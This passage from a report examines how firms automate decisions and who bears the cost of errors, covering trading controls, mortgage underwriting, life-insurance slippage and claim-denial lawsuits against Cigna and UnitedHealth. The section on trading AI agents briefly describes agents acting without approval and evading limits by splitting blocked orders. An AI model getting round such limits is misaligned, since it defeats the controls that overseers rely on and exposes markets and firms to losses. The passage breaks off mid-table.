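The trader found the mistake instead, at 9:07, 11 minutes after placing the order. The trader had opened a separate risk screen expecting to see a holding of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader canceled the order at 9:10. The trader had clicked through hundreds of warnings but recognized one unexpected number immediately, which suggests that the design of the warnings was a bigger problem than the trader's attention.

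### Who pays for a trading error

Insurance had little to do with how Knight or Citigroup controlled its trading. Both firms mainly lost their own money, which liability insurance doesn't cover. Banks and brokers also buy crime policies, which can cover losses from employee dishonesty and sometimes from unauthorized trading. But these policies generally exclude ordinary trading losses, and nobody in either case was dishonest. Insurers have good reason to be wary of covering trading losses, because a fully insured firm could keep its profits and pass its losses to the insurer.

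Knight's shareholders bore the loss instead. Finance Magnates (2013) reported that it almost bankrupted the company. US brokers must hold a minimum of liquid capital to stay in business, and Knight had trouble meeting the requirement. Within days it raised $400 million from outside investors, who got about 70% of the company in return. It merged with GETCO, another trading firm, the next year.

Losing most of a company in a week is a stronger incentive than any increase in premiums, but it comes too late to improve the controls. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data left over from a disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems needed limits. An insurer setting premiums from past losses might also have underestimated the risk, since Knight's next loss was about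 60 times as large.

Capital rules are a rough substitute for an insurance premium. Under international standards, banks must hold capital against operational risk, which includes software failures and typing errors. The amount depends mainly on the bank's income, and the standards allow an adjustment for its losses over the past ten years. The EU and the UK have left out that adjustment, so a bank there gets no automatic reduction for adding a hard block. Supervisors can still demand extra capital from a bank with weak controls.

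Regulators can fine firms for weak trading controls. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The fines totaled roughly $78 million, well above the $48 million trading loss. The PRA had repeatedly criticized Citigroup's trading controls since 2018 and treated the firm's failure to fix them as an aggravating factor. UK rules forbid firms to insure against regulators' fines, so Citigroup couldn't pass the cost to an insurer.

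Knight's $12 million penalty was less than 3% of its loss, so it probably added little to the incentive shareholders already had. But shareholders don't pay for all the harm. Knight's orders helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. Fines can make firms take account of that harm, but only up to the amount they can pay, a limit covered in the section on rare catastrophic failures.

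### AI agents that trade

Regulators are now examining AI agents, which can devise a trading strategy and carry it out without a fixed set of rules. In a December 2025 oversight report, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, listed agents acting without human approval as a risk. A month later, Ruppert reported in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that brokers were beginning to explore agents that execute trades. FINRA created no new rules for agents, but its existing rules and the securities laws still apply, so an agent's orders have to stay within the same limits as any others.

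The Bank of England has gone further in questioning whether the present rules are enough. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, argued that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do "is unlikely to be realistic". Trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but Breeden thought this could change quickly.

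Breeden's main worry about trading was that many agents might react in the same way to the same event. A limit at each firm wouldn't prevent this correlated failure, because every firm could stay within its own limit while they all sold at once. The Bank is running simulations to find out what makes agents herd, and Breeden raised the possibility of a kill switch that could limit or stop trading across a whole market.

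The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has put more emphasis on human approval. In its draft guidance in June, it proposed approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). In the final version, published in October, the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

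The FSB's approach is compatible with Breeden's if the triggers are rare, but a trigger based on the size of each transaction could miss a disaster. Knight's 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares, worth roughly $1,700. A rule requiring approval for any trade above $10,000 would have let nearly all of them through if most were close to that average. The trigger has to be based on the running total. It also has to go off rarely, or people will stop taking it seriously, as happened with Citigroup's pop-up.

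An agent might also get around a limit, for instance by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. ESMA already expects firms to stop human traders from doing this. For agents, the limit and the kill switch need to be in a separate system that the agent can't change. In December the Swiss regulator FINMA called for tighter control over what autonomous AI can access and closer monitoring of what it does, according to EconoTimes' *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance* (2026).

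Traders don't expect AI agents to replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an obvious interest in that answer, though their regulators share the concern about rogue agents.

### When an automatic stop is enough

Automatic limits work well in trading because a firm can measure its positions and losses within seconds and can stop sending orders fairly safely. When Knight stopped, it was still left with billions of dollars of unwanted positions, but they no longer grew. An airliner can't stop when its software fails, so someone or something has to keep flying it.

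Many other harms take too long to measure for automatic limits to be much use. When the breast screening AI in London began recalling too many women, researchers noticed within about two weeks, and an automatic limit on recalls could have caught the problem sooner. But a similar limit on missed cancers would help little, because many aren't found until the next screening, up to three years later.

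## Mortgage underwriting: lenders released from liability for automated checks

A bad mortgage can take years to default, so a lender can't rely on an automatic stop the way a trading firm can. US lenders have still automated most of the decision to lend. They have a direct incentive to do so, because the contracts under which they sell their mortgages release them from liability for some of the facts that software has checked.

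### Promises and buybacks

Many US lenders sell their mortgages to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to keep money available for home loans. The companies bundle the loans into securities and promise to pay investors even if borrowers default. The fee they charge for this guarantee works much like an insurance premium.

Fannie and Freddie rely on the lender's word for most of what they know about a loan. The lender promises that the loan meets their rules, for instance that the borrower's income and the house's value are stated correctly. Lawyers call these promises representations and warranties. If one proves false, Fannie or Freddie can make the lender buy the loan back, often after the borrower has stopped paying and the loan has lost much of its value.

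Buybacks became a serious threat after the 2008 crisis. In 2013 Bank of America agreed to pay Fannie Mae about $3.6 billion and buy back $6.75 billion of loans, mostly because of lending by Countrywide, which it had taken over. The fear of buybacks gives a lender a good reason to pay people to check its files, and releasing the lender from its promises about the loans weakens that reason.

### Software that stopped imitating people

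A mortgage underwriter is the employee who decides whether a loan is a reasonable risk. During the refinancing boom of 1992–93, lenders had too few underwriters, and approved loans took two months to close on average, according to *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003). Lenders turned to software to clear the backlog.

Some of the first automated systems copied the decisions of experienced underwriters. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2018) explains that this approach failed because defaults are rare, so few underwriters saw enough of them to learn which weaknesses in an application mattered. If 1% of loans default, an underwriter who approves 500 a year will approve about five that default, and may not hear about them for years.

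Freddie Mac instead estimated the risk from the records of past loans. One early version was a one-page worksheet that added and subtracted points, with a guideline maximum of 15 for acceptance. A borrower with debt payments above half of income got 30 points, but a 10% down payment and an excellent credit score took off 16, so the loan passed with 14. A borrower with the same down payment, small debts and a mediocre credit score got 17 and failed. The data showed that debt payments as a share of income at the start of a loan were a weak predictor of default, although most underwriters would have worried more about the first borrower.

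In 1995 Freddie released Loan Prospector, software that used this statistical approach, and Fannie released Desktop Underwriter. Early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie's existing manual rules, and the software became statistical around 1997. If Loan Prospector returned "accept", Freddie would buy the loan without further analysis. If it returned "caution", an underwriter had to review the application.

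### Underwriters against Loan Prospector

Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) compared Loan Prospector with human underwriters on nearly 1,000 loans that Freddie Mac had bought from one lender under an affordable-housing program. After the purchase, human underwriters had spent six months reviewing the loans again. The researchers ran the same loans through two versions of the software and checked which borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind by mid-2001.

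| | Loans accepted | Delinquency rate of accepted loans (all loans = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 |
| 1995 software | 44.8% | 0.21 |
| 2000 software | 87.4% | 0.70 |

The loans that human underwriters accepted performed slightly worse than the ones they rejected. The 2000 software accepted far more loans than the underwriters did, and those loans still performed better.

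The breakdown that Gates and colleagues reprint also shows what human review would have added to the software. Among loans that the 2000 version accepted, the delinquency rate was 0.66 for those that underwriters also accepted and 0.75 for those they rejected. Letting underwriters veto the software's approvals would have turned away about half of those borrowers and barely lowered the delinquency rate. Letting them approve loans that the software had flagged would have been worse, because the flagged loans they accepted had a rate of 3.52. That rate is uncertain because it comes from only about 70 loans.

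The test was somewhat unfair to people because the lender's own underwriters had already approved every loan, so the worst applications were gone before the comparison began. The 2000 version presumably also benefited from several more years of loan records. Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, which had an interest in the result, but Freddie Mac would bear much of the loss if the software was bad. The gap between 0.21 and 1.04 is also too large for these objections to explain easily.

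### What lenders get for following the software

Under Fannie Mae's current contract terms, set out in *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2025), a lender no longer has to promise that a borrower is creditworthy if the Desktop Underwriter software approves an eligible loan and the data the lender entered was accurate and complete. If the software can't assess the loan, the lender gets no such release, "even if the underwriter believes that the mortgage should be approved".

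In October 2016 Fannie went further with Day 1 Certainty, a program that Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie Assures Loan Quality with 'Day 1 Certainty'* (2016) described as a way to ease lenders' fear of buybacks. The program covers the borrower's data as well as the underwriting decision. Suppose a borrower earns $5,000 a month but the file says $6,000. The lender is liable if an employee miscalculated the figure from pay stubs, but Fannie won't enforce the lender's promise if Desktop Underwriter validated the figure against an approved income report that turned out to be wrong. Similar terms cover employment and assets, and Freddie offers comparable relief through its own software.

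Some of the terms penalize overrides. Lenders can use approved outside tools to calculate a self-employed borrower's income, but they lose the liability relief if they manually change the result. This applies even if an underwriter lowers the figure because they think the tool mistook a one-time payment for regular income. Fannie Mae's own Income Calculator has a better rule. The lender may use less income than the tool calculated but not more, so a manual change can only make the decision safer.

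Lenders must also investigate any information that conflicts with the data they entered. The relief doesn't apply if that investigation would have changed the data, even if the software validated it. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing the conflict, and the relief gives lenders less reason to pay a person to read the file.

### One house, valued two ways

An appraiser normally checks what a house is worth. With an appraisal waiver, which Fannie calls "value acceptance", the lender submits its own estimate or the borrower's, and Fannie accepts it without an appraisal. Freddie's version, Automated Collateral Evaluation (ACE), began in June 2017.

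Suppose a homeowner refinances with a $320,000 loan on a house valued at $400,000 but really worth $340,000. The borrower soon stops paying, and the house sells for $340,000, with costs of 15%. That leaves $289,000, which is $31,000 less than the debt. If the house had really been worth $400,000, the sale would have left $340,000 and covered the loan, so the whole loss comes from the wrong valuation.

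Fannie Mae's Collateral Underwriter software scores each human appraisal for risk from 1 to 5. If the score is 2.5 or below, Fannie Mae releases the lender from responsibility for the value. The table follows Fannie Mae's *Representations and Warranties on Property Value* (2023) and assumes that the lender was honest and entered the other data correctly.

| | Appraisal scored above 2.5 | Appraisal scored 2.5 or below | Waiver |
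|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the $400,000 value | Appraiser | Appraiser | Lender or borrower |
| Does the lender answer for the value? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it answer for the condition of the house? | Yes | Yes | Only after a recent disaster |
| Who bears the $31,000 loss? | Lender, if Fannie demands a buyback | Fannie | Fannie |

In the first case, the lender might recover some money from the appraiser, who may carry professional liability insurance. With a waiver, there is no appraiser to sue. Fannie may pass some of its own loss on to investors who have agreed to share the risk.

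If one loan in 1,000 ended this way, the release would save the lender an average of $31 a loan, much less than the roughly $550 the borrower saves by not paying for an appraisal. But a small lender might value the release at much more than $31 a loan, because buybacks also require cash. Without the release, a lender that made 10,000 such loans would need $3.2 million to buy back ten of them, often in a year when many other borrowers were also defaulting.

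The borrower gets no equivalent protection. A low appraisal can warn a buyer that the price is too high and help them negotiate a lower one, but a buyer whose lender accepts a waiver loses that warning. Fannie Mae doesn't guarantee that the value it accepts is correct, and it forbids lenders to tell borrowers that Fannie Mae has appraised the house.

### When a waiver is available

Desktop Underwriter must generally find an earlier appraisal of the same property before it offers an appraisal waiver, according to Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance* (2026). The automated check therefore depends on earlier human work, and as waivers spread, fewer new appraisals will replace the aging ones on file. Diagnostic AI has a similar problem if it displaces the doctors who label its training images.

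In a middle option, someone visits the house and records its features but doesn't estimate its value. Fannie Mae doesn't allow this option for homes worth $1 million or more, or for any manually underwritten loan. A lender that relies on human underwriters therefore can't use this cheaper process.

In 2025 the maximum home-purchase loan eligible for a waiver rose from 80% of the home's value to 90%, Independent Banker reported. This leaves much less room for error in the valuation. Before the costs of a sale, a house valued at $400,000 still covers an 80% loan if its true value is $320,000, but it covers a 90% loan only if it is worth at least $360,000.

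Appraisal Institute's *Putting Fannie Mae’s $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026) gives figures from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In March 2026, 28% of the loans that Fannie and Freddie bought had appraisal waivers, down from a peak of nearly 50% in 2021. The share was about half for refinances where the borrower took out no cash. Among Fannie's purchase loans for 80% to 90% of the home's value, the share rose from about 2% to 9% in a year. Most home buyers still get an appraisal. In February, 77.6% of Freddie's purchase loans and 85.7% of Fannie's had a traditional one, according to Appraisal Institute's *Residential Appraisals in 2026* (2026).

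Fannie estimates that waivers and similar programs have saved borrowers $3 billion since 2018. The Appraisal Institute, which represents appraisers, objects that Fannie just multiplied the number of loans by the $550 fee and hasn't said whether it subtracted the cost of collecting property data. The objection is fair, though saving $550 still helps a borrower.

### How waived loans perform

In the largest study, Freddie Mac's *Lowering Credit Risk*, Karamon and McManus (2024) compared 3.3 million loans with appraisal waivers to 2.3 million that met the basic requirements but had appraisals. After they adjusted for credit scores, loan size and other differences, the waived loans were 8.9% less likely to fall 90 days behind. The figure was 13.9% when they left out borrowers whose payments Freddie Mac had paused during the pandemic.

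This suggests that waivers did no detectable harm to the loans Freddie chose for them, but it doesn't show that skipping an appraisal makes a loan safer. Freddie's software offers waivers partly based on unpublished criteria, so it may pick safer loans in ways Karamon and McManus couldn't adjust for. In a footnote, they report a second method meant to correct for this, which reduced the effect by about 60% and left a remainder that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

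The timing was also favorable because the loans dated from 2017 to 2023, when US house prices rose strongly. A borrower with an overvalued house could often sell it and repay the loan. A 10% valuation error matters much more when prices fall.

Still, human appraisals set a low standard. Karamon and McManus cite a 1996 study in which more than 65% of appraisals for home purchases exceeded the sale price. Another study they cite found that appraisers who valued a house below the agreed price later got less work from the same lender. Such appraisers have the skill to stop a bad loan but a financial reason not to, so their check can easily become nominal. Rules that took effect in 2009 to protect appraisers' independence reduced the overvaluation.

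### What went wrong in 2008

Automated models probably caused only a small part of the losses in the mortgage crisis directly, even though the crisis is the obvious warning against automated lending. Nobody can divide the losses neatly by cause, since a single bad loan might combine an exaggerated income, an inflated appraisal, a loose rule and a house that later lost a third of its value.

The models greatly loosened the limit on debt payments. Manual guidelines typically kept these below 36% of a borrower's income, while Loan Prospector sometimes accepted 72% if the borrower was strong in other ways. Gates, Perry and Zorn's results suggest that this was a reasonable way to choose among borrowers, but it also let people borrow more, which could push up house prices.

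Economists disagree about how much automated underwriting raised house prices. Foote and colleagues found no large effect in the 1990s. Part of their evidence was that poorer areas, where they expected easier credit to matter most, did not become more expensive relative to richer ones. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) compared early users of Loan Prospector with early users of Desktop Underwriter, which still applied the old rules. Loan Prospector increased the share of loans that were large relative to income by about 10%, among both richer and poorer borrowers. House prices rose an extra 1.8% over three years where the market share of its early users was one standard deviation higher.

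Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's comparison is more convincing here, because lenders mostly chose the system of the company they already sold loans to, and the effect across all incomes explains why poorer areas didn't stand out. But it covers the 1990s, so at most it shows that automation helped start a boom that other factors then made much larger.

People made many of the worst decisions in the 2000s, when executives chose to sell loans that required little or no proof of income and to lend to borrowers with poor credit on terms they could afford only if house prices kept rising. Lenders that specialized in risky borrowers initially showed little interest in Fannie's and Freddie's systems. Automation sped up approval of such loans once lenders had decided to offer them, though, and Foote and colleagues suggest that it helped borrowers and lenders act on their optimism about house prices.

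False data would have misled both human and automated underwriters. Karamon and McManus cite a study of loans that banks packaged for investors without Fannie or Freddie. Nearly 45% had appraisals more than 5% above a model's estimate, and those loans were 34% more likely to become delinquent. Human appraisers had supplied the inflated values, and software that used them would have underestimated the risk.

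US house prices then fell by more than a quarter, which turned all these errors into losses at about the same time. Borrowers who lose their jobs can usually sell the house and repay the loan, unless they owe more than it is worth. A borrower with a 90% loan on a correctly valued $400,000 house could end up owing $360,000 on a house worth less than $300,000, even though neither a person nor a machine would have found a mistake in the loan file.

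The comparison between Loan Prospector and the underwriters measured whether the software separated safer loans from riskier ones, not how many loans would default in a bad year. Suppose the average default rate is 1%, and the loans the software accepts default at 0.7 times that rate, or 0.7%. If a housing crash raises the average to 5% and the ratio holds, the accepted loans default at 3.5%. The software still ranks borrowers correctly, but the default rate on the loans it approved is five times as high.

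Shared rules can also make local housing markets rise and fall together, a form of correlated failure. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices moved more closely together in counties whose lenders used the same systems, because one change to the software altered lending in all of them. Human underwriters weren't independent either, since most followed Fannie's and Freddie's written guidelines and valued houses using nearby sale prices, which the boom had already inflated.

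Fannie and Freddie bore too much of this risk to survive without help. The government took control of both in September 2008 and eventually put in about $190 billion. Their guarantee fees had not come close to covering the losses from a national fall in house prices.

### Where people still check

Fannie's and Freddie's systems handled about two-thirds of the mortgages that US lenders made in 2023, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan. People still underwrite many of the loans that the software won't approve. Gates, Perry and Zorn's results aren't encouraging about this arrangement, since people chose badly among exactly those loans. But a person can also ask for a missing document or correct an error in a credit report, which the researchers didn't test. (The next section covers applicants' legal rights to a human review.)

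Lenders must also check a sample of loans after closing, and these checks may reveal a fault that affects thousands of other loans. If a lender finds that it has broken a promise, it must tell Fannie Mae within 30 days. Some promises, which Fannie Mae calls "life-of-loan" representations and warranties, never lapse, no matter how well the borrower has paid.

Fannie Mae has also begun to regulate lenders' own AI. Its *Selling Policy Communications* lists an AI governance framework for lenders, which it issued in April 2026 and updated in October.

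### Accuracy, speed or liability relief?

Lenders probably took underwriters out of routine approvals mainly because the software was accurate. Fannie and Freddie wrote the rules and bore much of the loss when borrowers defaulted, so they had a strong reason to reject software that chose worse loans than people did. They were much like an insurer with excellent claims data, so they could reward automation with some confidence in ordinary years.

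Lenders adopted automated underwriting when they needed to process loans faster. In early 1997 they ran less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system. Use rose sharply during the refinancing boom of 1998, when lenders would otherwise have had to hire many more underwriters, and passed 60% by 2001. However, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that the software cut the time to closing by only about four days per loan, and some early users complained that it saved them no money.

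Day 1 Certainty came 15 years after that, so it can't explain the original change. Liability relief also doesn't explain the swings in appraisal waivers. Nearly 40% of the loans Freddie funded in the third quarter of 2020 had a waiver, compared with 8.4% in the second quarter of 2023 and 32% in March 2026. Lenders got relief on the home's value throughout. The mix of loans changed much more, because refinances, which qualify for waivers most easily, boomed when interest rates were low and nearly stopped when rates rose.

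Relief from liability matters more for whether lenders bring people back. A cautious lender can still order an appraisal when the software offers a waiver. But the borrower would pay about $550 and wait longer, and the lender would become responsible for the house's condition and, if the appraisal scored above 2.5, the house's value.

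## Life and health insurers: automating their own decisions

Life insurers have also automated much of their underwriters' work, but nobody releases them from liability for the software's mistakes the way Fannie Mae does for mortgage lenders. A life insurer that sells a policy to someone much sicker than it realized usually has to pay when that person dies. Health insurers have automated parts of the decision whether to pay for care, and the patient bears much of the loss when that decision is wrong.

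### Life insurance without a blood test

Applicants for large life insurance policies traditionally had a medical exam, gave blood and urine samples, and waited while an underwriter read their doctors' records. The underwriter then declined the application or assigned a risk class, which set the premium. Accelerated underwriting skips the exam and samples for applicants whose information suggests they are healthy. Software compares their application answers with sources such as prescription histories and often approves them without a human underwriter.

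*Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024), a study by two employees of the reinsurer Munich Re, reports that the first accelerated underwriting programs began in 2012 and most of the others in 2017 or 2018. Insurers still use the full underwriting process more often where a mistake would be expensive. The Actuary's *Accelerated Underwriting Analysis* reports that the most common age limit is 60 and that applicants for more than $1 million of cover are less likely to get accelerated approval.

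Skipping blood tests and doctors' notes saves insurers money and gives applicants less time to change their minds. But insurers also accept some people whom those checks would have shown to be bad risks.

### Mortality slippage

Actuaries call the cost of these mistakes mortality slippage. It is the percentage by which they expect deaths among accepted applicants to exceed the number the insurer priced for. The insurer priced for too few deaths because it accepted some applicants on better terms than full underwriting would have set, and so charged them too little for their risk of dying.

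Suppose an insurer accepts 10,000 people into a class in which it expects 1% to die over the life of the policy. Full underwriting would have put 800 of them in a class with a 1.5% death rate and declined another 100, whose death rate is 7%.

| What full underwriting would have done | People | Deaths priced for | Deaths to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 9,100 | 91 | 91 |
| Higher-risk class | 800 | 8 | 12 |
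| Declined | 100 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 110 |

Slippage is 10%. The 100 people who should have been declined make up 1% of customers but account for six of the ten extra deaths.

Real programs show a similar pattern. PartnerRe (2024), another reinsurer, looked at audits of programs that waive exams and lab tests and found that rare, severe risks that full underwriting would have declined contributed most to slippage. Hu and Pickett (2026), in *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates*, agree that missed declines are typically the largest contributor.

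If each policy in the example pays $250,000, the ten extra deaths cost $2.5 million, or $250 per customer, ignoring interest. An insurer that saved less than that on tests and underwriters would lose money, unless the easier process also brought in more business. Hu and Kocisak (2026), in *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, compare slippage to the cost of a sales promotion when it comes with more business. Hu, Pickett and Kocisak all work for the reinsurer RGA.

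Hu and Kocisak also estimate the cost of a milder mistake. A 35-year-old man who doesn't use tobacco applies for $250,000 of cover for 20 years, and the software puts him in the best class when he belongs in the standard one. That adds $69 to the present value of expected claims, which might well be less than the cost of a full check, whereas each missed decline in the example above costs $15,000. An insurer can therefore afford many small errors if it catches the few serious ones.

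### Keeping some of the full checks

Insurers test their software by comparing it with the process it replaced, because most customers in the accelerated process are young and healthy, and it would take decades to judge the software by their deaths. In a random holdout, the insurer puts randomly chosen applicants from the accelerated process through full underwriting, usually before making an offer. In a post-issue audit, it checks the customer's medical records after selling the policy.

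Seeman and Herzog collected the results of both methods for more than 33,000 people in 30 US programs.

| | Finding |
|---|---|
| Audited cases in which the full check gave the same risk class | 81% |
| Slippage estimated from random holdouts | 12% |
| Slippage estimated from post-issue audits | 15% |
| Tobacco users who hadn't disclosed it | 40% |

Insurers' lab tests routinely detect nicotine use, which a doctor may never have recorded, while medical records reveal past illnesses that a blood test can't. Holdouts may also underestimate the problem because some applicants withdraw when asked for a blood sample, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so. Seeman and Herzog cite an insurer survey that put the average withdrawal rate at 10%.

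Slippage has risen over time, and more individual programs have worsened than improved. Seeman and Herzog suggest applicants and agents may be learning which route avoids the blood test. Slippage is lower on larger policies, possibly because human underwriters review more of them, although wealthier customers may also differ in other ways.

Random holdouts give insurers much better evidence than most of the organizations in earlier sections have. They show what a full human check would have found in cases the software approved, which an insurer's claims record can't show. Munich Re's Canadian business stresses in *Random holdouts* that the holdouts are meant to measure the program, since a small random sample can't catch many bad risks directly. They may also deter some applicants from lying, because applicants know they could be tested.

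The sample has to be fairly large because the estimate depends heavily on a few missed declines. With 300 holdouts, the insurer in the example would find three missed declines on average. If it found none, as it would about 5% of the time, it would estimate slippage at 4% instead of 10%. If it found six, it would estimate 16%. With 3,000 holdouts, the estimate would usually fall between 8% and 12%. The Society of Actuaries' *Confusing the Matrix* describes an insurer whose prices allow for 8% slippage. An audit of 300 cases appears consistent with that assumption, but an audit of 3,000 shows that 8% is too low.

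Even with a large sample, insurers can disagree about the amount of slippage. Suppose the software and full underwriting both accept 9,800 people. The software also accepts 100 whom full underwriting would decline, and declines 100 whom full underwriting would accept. If the software is wrong about both groups, and people who deserve to be declined die at seven times the normal rate, slippage is about 6%. If the software is wrong about the first 100 but right to decline the second 100, slippage is zero, because full underwriting would have accepted just as many bad risks. Hu and Pickett explain that insurers have used both assumptions, and only the eventual deaths can show which is right.

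Holdouts are unpopular because they delay sales and annoy applicants who expected a quick answer. Munich Re recommends several hundred to 1,000 a year. In Canada, insurers held out about 5% of eligible applications for $500,000 or more in 2025. But Munich Re complains that some insurers run holdouts with no process for using the results. Insurers can also audit fewer policies than they planned. In a survey of ten companies that the Society of Actuaries (2019) presented at a seminar, insurers aimed to audit an average of 18.7% of accelerated policies but audited 10.4%.

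Still, life insurers have strong reasons to take these results seriously, because they and their reinsurers pay for most of the slippage. US insurers can generally cancel a policy for a serious misstatement in its first two years, which lets them pass some of the cost back to customers who lied, but they can't do that to an honest customer whose illness the software missed.

The incentive is weaker when the software puts applicants in a worse class than full underwriting would have. Seeman and Herzog count these cases as negative slippage. This is correct as accounting, because those customers are overpaying, but overcharging one customer can then offset undercharging another in the insurer's figures.

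### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check bills for tests and treatments that patients had already received. It compared each procedure with the patient's diagnosis and picked out claims for care that Cigna considered medically unnecessary. A Cigna doctor then signed the denials.

The news organization ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors could deny a claim without opening the patient's file, according to Hilton (2025) in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

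A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each denial would take 100 hours to get through 300,000 of them. If the doctor costs $150 an hour, that is $15,000, or 5 cents a denial. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours and cost $3.75 million, or $12.50 a denial. The longer review would not reduce what Cigna pays in claims, because a doctor reading the files could only turn denials into payments.

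If ProPublica's figures are right, this is a clear example of nominal review, because nobody can compare a patient's history with a treatment in 1.2 seconds. The doctor's signature let Cigna say that a doctor had made the decision. Cigna had promised this in its health plans, and the patients suing it say California law required it.

Cigna calls the report misleading. It says that PxDx is a simple sorting process that uses neither AI nor an algorithm, and that it speeds up payments for common, fairly cheap treatments. Cigna adds that most patients pay nothing extra even when it denies a claim, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. These are fair points about how much harm PxDx does, but they don't explain what purpose the doctor served.

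Cigna's plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. Its main defense of the medical director's signature was that using PxDx under a doctor's control met this requirement. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in March 2025, holding that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

The ruling let the patients pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to them. However, Drozd dismissed their claims for the denied benefits but allowed them to try again, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. Three of the six named plaintiffs couldn't pursue the PxDx claims because Cigna gave evidence that PxDx hadn't handled their denials.

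By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the two sides proposed October 29 as the date for the patients to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

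### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth is harder to judge, because its doctors do what the company describes as real reviews. The case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health program for older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care for patients recovering in nursing facilities after a hospital stay. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of about six million others to predict how long the patient will need to stay.

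Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry.

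UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. If they aren't sure a stay is necessary, they send the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's records and decides. New physicians get eight to twelve weeks of training.

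Software could still influence the outcome a good deal under this arrangement, because the coordinators decide which cases the physicians see. Potter describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict had projected, with staff who missed it risking discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. A coordinator with that target has a strong reason to question any stay that runs past the prediction, even if a physician makes the final decision.

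A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). Because naviHealth brought in new staff and procedures at the same time, the increase doesn't prove that the software caused the denials. It also doesn't prove that the denials were wrong.

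The most often quoted error rate for nH Predict, 90%, comes from the lawsuit's allegation that patients won about 90% of their appeals. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, which would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals out of 10,000 denials. Almost nothing can be inferred from this about the overall error rate, because the other 9,980 denials could all have been right or all wrong, and patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal.

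Potter reports that insurers across Medicare Advantage denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded, so roughly one denial in ten was overturned. Some were probably overturned because of new paperwork rather than a mistake in the first decision.

The lawsuit began in November 2023, and a court has since dismissed several of its claims because federal law overrides them. The remaining claims are that UnitedHealth broke its contract and failed to deal with patients in good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the case depends on whether they did.

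In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it had designed nH Predict to replace physicians' judgment, how much money it expected to save, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who used the software. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code. Georgetown Law's list of filings in the case, which runs to September 18, includes no decision on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

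The patients want compensation partly for overpaying. They argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that their premiums paid for people to review claims, and that they would have paid less if they had known about nH Predict. Awarding damages on this theory would require estimating what human review is worth to a customer. UnitedHealth wants to block this claim with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from challenging a price that a regulator has approved. On September 1 the court allowed UnitedHealth to add that defense.

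### Who pays for the mistake

Life and health insurers have opposite reasons to worry about their software's mistakes, because different people pay for them.

| Mistake | Who mostly pays | How it comes to light |
|---|---|---|
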